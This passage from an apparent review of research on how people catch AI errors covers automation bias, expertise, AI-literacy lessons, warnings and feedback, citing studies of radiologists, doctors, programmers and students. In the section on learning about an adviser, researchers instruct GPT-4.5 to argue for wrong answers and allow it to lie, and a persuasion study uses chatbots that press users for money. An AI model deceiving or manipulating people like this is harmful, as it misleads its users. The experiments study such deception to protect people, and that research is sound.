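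A better test for bias would vary when people see the AI's answer. One group would see it before thinking about the question, and the other after writing down their own answer. Both groups would end up with the same information, so if people were simply weighing the evidence, the two groups should reach the same conclusions on average. If those who saw the AI's answer first follow it more often, they are anchoring on it. Existing results hint at such a difference. In the judgements that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who had already formed a view usually kept it when the AI disagreed. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people normally move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, whereas their own participants, who did not have to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, largely adopted it. But these studies differ in too many other ways to show that order is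 the cause.

Another sign of bias would be failing to adjust to an assistant's known track record. Shaw and Nave gave people feedback from which they could have learned that the assistant was wrong half the time, yet they still followed 58% of its wrong answers when they consulted it. This is the strongest evidence of bias in either set of experiments, though people had only seven puzzles from which to learn the error rate. Researchers could also record what people look up. If someone has a source open, has a reason to doubt the answer and is paid to be right, they aren't sensibly saving effort by not looking. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether their participants consulted other sources.

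The two explanations call for different training. If people defer because they overestimate a model's accuracy on obscure questions, teaching them where it is weak should help. But if they defer because they saw its answer first, they could still be drawn to that answer even if they knew the model's exact error rate. In that case, the editor would do better to look up the date before opening the draft.

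## How much expertise helps

Knowing the subject, knowing how AI models work, and using a chatbot often are all called expertise, but they help in different ways. If an AI draft gives the wrong opening year for a bridge, a historian of bridges should be better than most editors at noticing, because the historian can compare that year with the right one. An editor with a degree in machine learning may also do better than most, knowing that models often get obscure dates wrong, but that knowledge doesn't show whether this date is wrong. An editor who has used a chatbot every day for two years may have an advantage too, but will have learned only from the mistakes they noticed.

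### Knowledge of the subject

Radiologists are well suited to a study of how subject knowledge helps, because their experience varies widely and their cases have agreed answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system that did not exist. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

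*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the results by experience. When the AI's suggestions were correct, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, those figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. Experience made almost no difference when the advice was good, so a hospital that compared its radiologists only on those cases would not have learned whom to rely on when the system failed. When the advice was bad, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still rated over half of the mammograms incorrectly. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study, that he found this surprising.

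The fall compares wrong advice with good advice, not with no advice, so it doesn't measure how much harm the wrong advice did. Sánchez points out that wrong suggestions were far more common than in the systems hospitals use, and that no patient depended on the ratings.

Sánchez also describes a smaller eye-tracking study that did include a comparison without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, they typically found 71% on their own and 39% with the AI. With only ten readers, the size of this drop is uncertain. The readers knew just as much about cancer in both conditions, so the AI must have changed how they used their knowledge. Teaching them more about cancer would probably not have closed the gap.

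Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found much stronger protection, and in people still in training. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented cases, which ChatGPT-4 Turbo had written and two radiologists had checked. Each case described the scan in words and gave an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. About half of the estimates were wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents then rated the case and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. Ten residents were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

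| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' ratings: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists' ratings: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists' ratings: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Residents' choice of next step: early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents' choice of next step: advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The advanced residents could also tell which estimates to distrust. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the early-stage residents. Someone who was suspicious of AI in general would have given low ratings to both right and wrong estimates.

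One likely reason the residents resisted wrong advice, while the veteran radiologists followed it, is that the residents had the findings in writing. If a report describes a mass with all the features of cancer and the AI puts the risk at 20%, a trained reader can see the conflict on the page. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had to find those features in an image, and a suggested rating may affect what a person thinks they see. The errors in the estimates shown to the residents were also large and frequent, which may have put the residents on guard.

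The simulation can't settle the matter because it had only ten people in each group and no cases without AI. Some of the early-stage residents' mistakes may have had nothing to do with the AI's advice, since these residents put only 44% of the cancers in the correct BI-RADS group even when the AI was right.

Doctors who review AI-drafted messages to patients have a task closer to reading a chatbot's answer. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply, and planted errors in four of the drafts. The errors were factual inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, which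 implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, so they must have edited some of the others without fixing the error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

These doctors were trying to answer patients rather than hunt for errors, and most people also come across fabrications while focused on another task. Like the quiz-tested *Lord of the Rings* readers, the doctors may have known the relevant facts but failed to use them. But a catch rate based on 20 doctors and four errors is imprecise, and we can't calculate d' without knowing how often the doctors wrongly changed the good drafts.

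Experts can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct output. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the doctors benefited so little from a model that was better at the task than they were. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. In the second case, the confidence that protects experts from fabrications would also stop them from accepting corrections.

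Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cite earlier research in which non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong AI output more often. They also cite evidence that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. These findings may be connected, since a cardiologist can check a claim about heart rhythms with a few seconds' thought, whereas a student would have to look it up. If subject knowledge helps mainly by making claims easier to check, it should help much less with a claim the cardiologist would also have to look up, such as the title of an obscure paper.

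### Knowledge of AI

Knowing how models go wrong might help even someone who doesn't know the subject. In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) tested this with programmers. The journal BISE accepted their plan in January 2025, before they collected any data, so they could not fit their hypotheses to the results (BISE, *Registered Reports*).

That plan, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, sets out three rounds. In each, participants write a short piece of Python code, see a version by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and may revise their own. They then learn how both versions did on a set of tests. In the second round, some participants receive Copilot code that refers to columns missing from the data file. Copilot had no access to the file, so it filled in plausible names. Participants could catch the error by comparing the column names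 in the code with those in the file, which they could see.

The researchers measured how far each person's final code moved from their first attempt towards Copilot's version, with 0 for no movement and 1 for full adoption. People with higher AI literacy took less of the advice, especially when it was bad, "but not exclusively". So they were both more suspicious in general and better at telling bad advice from good. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, a summary of the published article by the company OwnYourAI, reports that the study included 542 programmers and that advice-taking fell by 3.5% for each standard deviation increase in AI literacy. By that figure, a programmer with higher AI literacy than about 84% of the others would take only about 3.5% less advice than an average one.

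The more literate programmers also seem to have understood the error better. One wrote, "I think the AI didn't know the variable names", which was exactly the problem. A less literate participant blamed the AI for "not having good understanding of programming language".

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, seem to have found the reverse. They asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, people got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. In a second study, 245 people using ChatGPT got an average of 13.3 right and estimated 17.1, even though the researchers offered extra pay for accurate estimates.

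In both studies, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores by more. The correlations were about 0.2, so self-rated understanding accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in overestimation. Self-rated understanding had almost no correlation with actual scores (−0.06 and −0.04).

Fernandes and colleagues also asked how confident people were in each answer. When a right and a wrong answer from the same person were compared, the person had been more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, against 50% by chance. Telling right answers from wrong ones is closer to catching fabrications than estimating one's total score is. Technical understanding didn't help here either. Its correlation with this measure was not significant in the first study and was negative (−0.21) in the second.

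These results are compatible with those from the programmers, because following bad advice and overestimating one's own performance are different mistakes. Suppose an AI gets 10 of 20 questions wrong, and two people accept all its correct answers. Ana, who knows a lot about AI, follows six of the wrong answers and corrects four, so she scores 14 but thinks she scored 18. Ben, who knows little about AI, follows eight and corrects two, so he scores 12 but thinks he scored 14. Ana followed less bad advice than Ben but overestimated her score by twice as much.

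Knowledge of AI was also more useful in the programming task. People who knew that Copilot could not see the data file had a reason to check the column names against the file, which was available to them. Knowing how developers train a neural network doesn't help someone decide which of five conclusions follows from an argument about lie detectors.

Another problem is that people in the logic studies rated their own AI literacy. People who are generous about their own abilities will tend to report both a good understanding of AI and a high score, and this alone could produce a correlation of 0.2. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the data don't show that one causes the other.

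For the same reason, the programmers' results don't show that teaching people about AI would make them rely less on bad advice. Leffrang and colleagues measured how much participants already knew, and those who knew more probably differed in other ways. The researchers planned to adjust for programming skill, trust in AI, age and several other things, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't measured, such as how carefully a person reads.

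People who know more about AI may also be less keen on it in general. Futurism's *Mirror World* describes an experiment in which 234 undergraduates said whether they would use AI to help write four papers, and those with lower AI literacy were more willing. If reluctant people take less advice of every kind, teaching enthusiasts about AI might not make them equally reluctant. Separating the effect of knowledge from that of reluctance requires a trial that teaches some people about AI and not others.

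### Experience of using AI

People who use an AI system often have more chances to learn where it fails. The plan by Leffrang and colleagues cites a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, in which clinicians who said they were unfamiliar with AI were seven times as likely to align their treatment decisions with its recommendations. This may not show that experience protects people, because "familiar" could mean that the clinicians had used AI or that they had read about it. As with the programmers, the familiar clinicians may also have differed from the others in other ways.

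In the programming experiment, according to OwnYourAI, people who received code with invented columns took 5.6% less of it than others took of good code. They then learned that the code had failed its tests, and in the next round, when the advice was good again, they took 9.4% less of it than the others did. Learning of the fabrication made them warier of correct advice than they had been of the fabricated code. One episode can't show what years of use would do, but it shows that experience of errors can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

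Experience may also make people feel more competent than they are. In the studies by Fernandes and colleagues, people who rated their practical skill with AI more highly were more confident in their answers (correlations of 0.24 and 0.22) but did not score significantly higher.

Long use of AI might even weaken the subject skills that help people catch its mistakes. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. They found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection system, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The drop may reflect differences between the patients in the two periods rather than lost skill, and any loss of skill may not be permanent.

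### Invented citations in courts and at conferences

Outside the laboratory, invented citations are the best-documented fabrications that professionals miss. They are also among the easiest to check, because a reader can find out whether a court decision exists without understanding it.

Many other lawyers have made the same mistake as those who filed a brief citing six invented decisions. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about invented material in filings. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025. Many of these cases involve people who were representing themselves, but lawyers account for a substantial share.

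AI researchers also miss fabricated citations. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented citations in roughly 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Those papers were about 1% of the more than 4,800 it had scanned. The researchers presumably knew their subject, knew how language models work and had used them. Expert reviewers had also approved the papers.

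Neither count gives a catch rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations these professionals saw. When a lawyer spots one in a draft and deletes it, no database records it. If 500 filings with an invented case reached a court, the catch rate was 50% if 1,000 drafts had contained one, and 99% if 50,000 had. The database also leaves out inventions that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. Its total could rise because more lawyers use AI or because more judges look for its mistakes. The 1% from NeurIPS is a share of papers, not of fabrications, so it doesn't give a catch rate either.

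It's also unclear how many of these errors anyone examined. A lawyer who never looks up a case has not judged it to be genuine, and a reviewer assessing an experiment may not read the references. Lawyers already have a professional duty to check what they file, and they know how to search for a case. Those who file invented cases may need a firmer habit of looking them up more than practice at spotting ones that seem false.

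## Lessons and warnings about AI

Researchers can test whether knowledge of AI itself protects people by teaching some of them how models work and fail, teaching others something else, and giving everyone the same mix of right and wrong answers.

A lesson might teach an editor that models often get obscure dates wrong, remind her to compare a date with what she knows, or show her how to check it. It might also just make her more suspicious, so researchers have to count both the wrong answers people accept and the correct ones they reject.

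### Lessons that take a few minutes

Puppart and Aru (2025) counted both in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. In October 2024, they gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. Before starting, 17 students spent about a minute reading an introduction to what ChatGPT is and what it is good at. The other 19 read the same introduction and then a lesson, which together took a little over four minutes.

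The lesson explained that ChatGPT writes by predicting the next word, and gave advice on writing prompts. Screenshots showed typical errors, such as ChatGPT describing the Estonian statesman Jaan Tõnisson as a wrestler. The lesson warned that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong, and that it can explain quantum physics well but then fail a simple logic problem. Its three closing tips were to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning, and check facts in other sources.

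The students then decided whether to use each of ChatGPT's solutions.

| | Introduction only | Introduction and lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct solutions rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| d' | about 0.73 | about 0.37 |
| c | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The difference in over-reliance was not statistically significant, but the difference in under-reliance was. The last two rows treat rejecting a solution as detecting an error. Students without the lesson rejected 44.1% of the wrong solutions and 19.1% of the right ones, which gives a d' of z(44.1%) − z(19.1%), or about 0.73. Students with the lesson rejected 51.3% of the wrong solutions and 36.8% of the right ones, which gives a d' of z(51.3%) − z(36.8%), or about 0.37. On these figures, the lesson made students more suspicious and worse at telling wrong solutions from right ones.

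That d' calculation is only illustrative, because it uses group averages rather than each student's answers, and the sample was tiny. Students who had the lesson rejected 28 of 76 correct solutions and the others rejected 13 of 68, so a few different choices would have changed the result considerably. The study also doesn't show that the lesson failed to reduce over-reliance. Students varied so much that the lesson could have lowered over-reliance by about 27 percentage points, raised it by about 13, or had any effect in between.

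Puppart and Aru find the extra false alarms hard to explain. They doubt that the lesson created a general aversion to ChatGPT, because students would then have accepted fewer wrong solutions too. But the students did accept slightly fewer. If the lesson had raised suspicion enough to produce these false alarms and left d' unchanged, over-reliance would have dropped from 56% to about 35%, and the data don't rule out a true drop that large.

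Some students may also have rejected a solution without thinking it was wrong. Rejecting it let them try the puzzle themselves, and they had just been taught that ChatGPT is no replacement for thinking. If that encouraged them to do their own work, the rise in under-reliance is partly due to diligence. But the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options, so students who rejected a correct solution could not get that puzzle right.

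Many of the mistakes that students missed were visible in the solutions themselves. In a puzzle about an old-fashioned scale, ChatGPT calculated that one object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer. They could have caught this by looking carefully at the calculation, without knowing how language models work. The lesson doesn't seem to have made students look more carefully, since both groups took about 1.6 minutes to decide on each solution. It's also unclear whether more time would have helped, because students who took longer accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more correct ones.

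The tips were of little use in this test because students were judging screenshots and couldn't ask the same question again or request a fuller explanation. The experiment therefore shows how the lesson affected their judgement of a finished answer, not how it would affect someone who can question the model.

Puppart and Aru report that earlier lessons of similar length had better results. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that people relied less on wrong advice after reading a short warning that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. If people accepted less wrong advice and more correct advice, their d' must have risen. So a few minutes of reading can apparently help people tell correct advice from wrong advice, at least in some settings.

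### Urging people to be sceptical

A warning is the easiest lesson to give, and many chatbots display one. The warning that Nahar and colleagues tested seemed to help readers, but a stronger appeal for scepticism did not help in *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), by the psychologists Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau.

In one study, 131 people sorted pictures into two categories, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some sorted unfamiliar geometric shapes by rules they had learned, and others separated real photographs from AI-generated images. Before the second session, one group learned that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors. The other group learned the same but was also urged to be cautious and told that the errors might be obvious to a human, that intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones, and that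 they should decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell steadily to about 45%, and then recovered.

In this experiment, d' measures how well people sorted the pictures, so a rise means they did better with the advice than without it. It rose by 0.89 in the group with neutral instructions and by 0.85 in the group told to be sceptical, practically the same amount. When the advice was wrong, it fell by 0.68 and 0.64, again too close to tell apart. When the advice was right, it rose by 1.5 and 1.4, a small but probably real difference. The instruction to be sceptical therefore slightly reduced the benefit of good advice and gave people little or no protection from bad advice. Peters told TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, that the instruction "had hardly any impact on the use of advice".

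This experiment made it hard for a warning to show a benefit. Even the neutral group had heard that the AI could make errors, so the experiment compared a strong warning with a mild one rather than with no warning. The researchers also chose at random which pieces of advice would be wrong, so people couldn't learn where the AI tended to fail. They could catch an error only by sorting the picture correctly without help, and being told to trust their intuition doesn't help people who can't tell a real face from a generated one.

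Other lessons have made people more resistant to AI, which is different from making them better at catching its errors. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a 15-minute tutorial in which people act as a language model in training. They guess the next word, imitate sample answers, and pick which of two replies would earn a higher reward. A score on the screen gets worse when they choose badly. The tutorial also shows how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

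Some of the 274 participants watched a video on the history of AI instead of doing the tutorial. Afterwards, everyone talked with a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, pressed them for money without naming a cause, or steered them towards certain hotels. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial than after the video. If half of the video group had been persuaded, that would correspond to about 37% of the tutorial group. The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

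Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may have built a general resistance, because it made both the charity appeal and the money-seeking chatbot less persuasive. They also see signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial offered more to the charity than those who hadn't ($72 against $63) and less to the money-seeking chatbot ($43 against $61). This is weak evidence, since no one actually paid and the comparison leaves out everyone who refused. Declining to donate is also a poor measure of whether a person would notice a false statement, because an appeal for Save the Children can be entirely true.

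The tutorial raised people's scores on a questionnaire about their own AI literacy, but those scores did not predict who would be persuaded. Judging a course by how much people say they have learned could therefore miss both its benefits and its failures.

### Workshops and longer courses

A longer lesson leaves time to practise. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The pupils learned how language models produce text, why their answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why even fluent answers need scrutiny. They discussed common faults in answers with the whole class, then worked in small groups to predict whether a prompt would get a good answer, try it, and revise it if necessary.

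Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out some of the information the chatbot needed, which usually led to a vague or incomplete answer.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
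| Follow-up question asked after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Final score, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The difference for good prompts was not significant, so the workshop did not clearly make pupils reject everything more often. But pupils who attended were not significantly better at telling poor prompts from good ones either, with a d' of 0.53 against 0.28 for those who did not attend. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop helped pupils act on a problem more than it helped them notice one. For example, when pupils replaced a good prompt with one of their own, only those who had not attended gave markedly worse answers, so a false alarm does less harm if the person knows what to do next.

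The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable rather than pupils at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The comparison group had no alternative session, so two hours of attention to the subject, whatever the content, might have produced some of the effect. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test.

A vague answer differs from a fabrication. A follow-up question can get a chatbot to supply a missing detail, but that detail may just as easily be invented. Encouragingly, workshop pupils' judgements of whether an answer was correct depended more on the quality of the prompt. However, that analysis compared their judgements with the type of prompt, not with the truth of each claim, and the study did not test whether pupils checked facts against outside sources. The study is better evidence that a workshop helps pupils get useful answers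 than that it helps them catch false ones.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its false answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary medical references. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT.

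Doctors who received the planted errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, including three in which both groups received good advice. If the errors did not affect scores on those three, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

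The trial shows that harm remained after training, but it can't show whether training reduced the harm, because all the doctors had taken the course. The course halved the harm if wrong recommendations would have lowered untrained doctors' scores by 28 points overall, and made no difference to it if they would have lowered them by 14. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference it found combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of right advice.

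A more positive result from the same research group has the same problem. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors with AI training diagnosed similar cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The paper presents this as support for AI education, but both groups had been trained, so the difference measures the value of the model.

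The doctors in Pakistan gained more than those in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 hardly helped. Learning to use the model may explain the larger gain, but the doctors in Pakistan also started far lower, which left much more room for improvement, and the two trials involved different doctors in different health systems.

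Even with training, the doctors in Pakistan scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone. If they scored lower because they rejected some of its correct suggestions, trusting it more would have helped. In the trial with planted errors, more trust would have done harm. A course that makes doctors trust AI more or less in general will help in one of these situations and do harm in the other.

Training people to use a model well can make its errors more damaging. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Of the consultants working without GPT-4, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those who used it and about 60% of those who used it after some training in writing prompts. The training may have made consultants more confident in the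 tool without showing them when to doubt it. Teaching people to write prompts is therefore a poor substitute for teaching them to check answers, though many AI literacy courses combine the two.

### Why some lessons help more than others

Some of the disagreement between these studies may be due to chance, particularly where the samples are small. The studies also measured different things, and a study of persuasion or prompting may not measure how well people catch errors.

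The content of a lesson probably matters too. A lesson is most likely to help people tell right answers from wrong ones if it teaches them to notice something that is more common in the wrong ones. Chiang and Yin's text gave readers a reason to treat familiar and unfamiliar cases differently. The Estonian lesson fairly warned students that ChatGPT's mistakes can be unpredictable, but that doesn't help in deciding which of eight puzzles it got wrong.

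*Unbundling Digital Media Literacy Tips* (2026) supports this explanation, although it concerns social media posts rather than AI answers. In two experiments, tips that drew attention to a post's source made people better at telling accurate posts from inaccurate ones, because the source was a good guide to accuracy in the posts they saw. Tips that encouraged general scepticism did not make people better at this.

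A lesson for lawyers might say that models often invent case citations, and a lesson for programmers might say that a model can't know the column names in a file it hasn't seen. Both point people to particular claims they can check, whereas "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every sentence on the page. But even the better lessons only help people decide what to look up, without identifying which citation is invented.

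A lesson can also fail because people already know what it teaches. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's limitations did not report learning significantly more about them than the students who had read only the introduction. Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may already have been well aware of these limitations. If so, students probably accepted an object weighing minus 200 grams for some reason other than not knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

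Automation bias is one alternative explanation. In both the Estonian experiment and the one with planted diagnoses, people could see the AI's answer before they had settled on their own. A lesson doesn't change that order, so they could still anchor on the AI's answer. This would also explain why telling people to be sceptical helps so little. Someone trying to be critical may look for reasons to doubt the AI's answer, find none, and never consider other answers.

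The type of AI may matter as well. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people might not trust in the same way as ChatGPT. A bare prediction contains little to persuade a reader, but a chatbot's solution comes with several steps of reasoning, and a reader who follows the first few may assume that the rest are sound. A text that protects people from wrong predictions might therefore do less to protect them from wrong chatbot solutions. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving the same lesson before both kinds of advice.

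Rating the accuracy of each AI answer seems to help even people who have already had lessons. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Some doctors saw only the recommendations, while others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, next to each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average judgement of three other language models. The doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

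The trial tested the two kinds of information together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But the overall accuracy figure was the same for every case, so it could not have shown a doctor which three recommendations were wrong. The traffic lights could have, if the other models detected the errors. The doctors may have been no better at spotting errors themselves. If all three models had shared ChatGPT's mistake, a green light would have given the doctors another reason to accept it.

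## Practice with errors and feedback

Practice can show people which AI mistakes they themselves would miss, which a lesson about AI mistakes seldom does. A person judges an answer, learns whether it was true, and adjusts before judging the next one.

Suppose an editor practises on 50 dates from AI drafts. She accepts or rejects each date, notes how sure she is, and then sees the correct one. If 10 of the 50 were wrong, she learns roughly how far to trust the system. If 8 of those 10 belonged to minor local bridges, she also learns to be more suspicious of dates for such bridges. If she misjudged a third of the dates she felt certain about, she learns to look dates up even when she feels certain.

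These gains differ in value. Knowing the error rate mostly changes a trainee's response bias (how readily she calls a claim fabricated), while a good cue raises her d' (how well she tells fabricated claims from accurate ones). Confidence that better matches her accuracy helps her decide which of her judgements to check, though it doesn't reveal errors.

In everyday use, people seldom get full feedback on their judgments. The careful reader from the earlier example rejected 60 of 100 false answers and 180 of 900 true ones. If she looks up everything she rejected, she finds that three-quarters of those answers were true. She doesn't find out about the 40 false answers she accepted, so she learns to be less suspicious even though she missed two fifths of the errors.

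Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe a similar process among people who work with automated aids in *Misuse of automation*. Each correct recommendation increases trust, so people check less, and if nothing goes wrong, they check even less. A failure reduces trust and leads people to check more, but only if somebody notices it.

People have trouble noticing a language model's failures because they mostly ask about things they don't already know. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) give other reasons why feedback is scarce. The results of financial or dietary advice may take a long time to appear, a failed job application has many possible causes, and some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 14% of respondents were unsure whether they had ever encountered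 a hallucination.

### What people learn about an adviser

Jones and his co-authors ran four experiments to test whether people learn how reliable an AI adviser is. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie.

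The third experiment had 420 students. On the first four questions, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each question. The fifth question was one the student had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it persuaded the students who could converse with it.

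| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students were much more likely to follow the adviser that had been right. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence that people need feedback to learn how reliable an adviser is, but not that they learned to find a false claim, because all four figures are shares of people who gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Among students whose adviser had been right, 67% of those who received feedback did this, against 38% of those who didn't. They had correctly learned that the adviser had been reliable, and this made them more likely to miss its first error. If feedback had taught students to examine the claims themselves,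 it should have helped this group too.

The other students in this experiment saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without giving an argument. With feedback, they too followed a source with a good record more often than one with a bad record (25% versus 6%). They must have relied on the source's record and what they already believed.

The fourth experiment comes closer to testing whether people can tell true claims from false ones. Everyone received feedback, and on the last question the AI adviser, now GPT-5, argued for the right answer half the time. It persuaded 78% of people when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. If refusing to be persuaded counts as rejecting the claim, d' was only about 0.4. Shaw and Nave's participants reached about 1.2 with feedback, but they were also paid for correct answers. Four rounds is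 very little practice, so the result doesn't show what longer practice could do.

Students who received no feedback still had some ability to tell good advice from bad. On the first four questions of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet those who had faced four wrong arguments were no warier on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Students seem to have needed official confirmation that particular claims were wrong before they came to doubt the adviser itself.

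People sometimes follow an adviser even after feedback has confirmed its errors. In the first experiment, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row, with feedback each time, still persuaded 61% of people on the last question, where they were unsure of the answer. They rated its reliability at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, so many followed advice from a source they considered poor. On a two-choice question, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can pick the other answer, but few participants seem to have done this.

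These experiments made learning about an adviser easier in some ways than it is with a real model, because the feedback was immediate and most of the records were perfectly good or perfectly bad. A real model may be right about one subject and wrong about another, and nobody tells the user the right answer after each conversation. But participants had only five conversations in one session and earned nothing for being right, so people with more practice or more at stake might learn more.

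### Meeting failures during training

In older experiments with automated aids, people could check an aid's advice against accurate instruments, which were a better guide than the aid's record. Practice could therefore teach them to keep checking, even if it didn't help them recognise wrong advice on sight.

Reichenbach and her co-authors trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When a fault occurred, an automated aid suggested a diagnosis, and students could click on tank levels, flow meters and graphs to check it. The researchers told everyone that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check. Half the students then received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, while the others saw only correct ones. The simulation provided feedback by keeping the alarm red if a student ordered the wrong repair.

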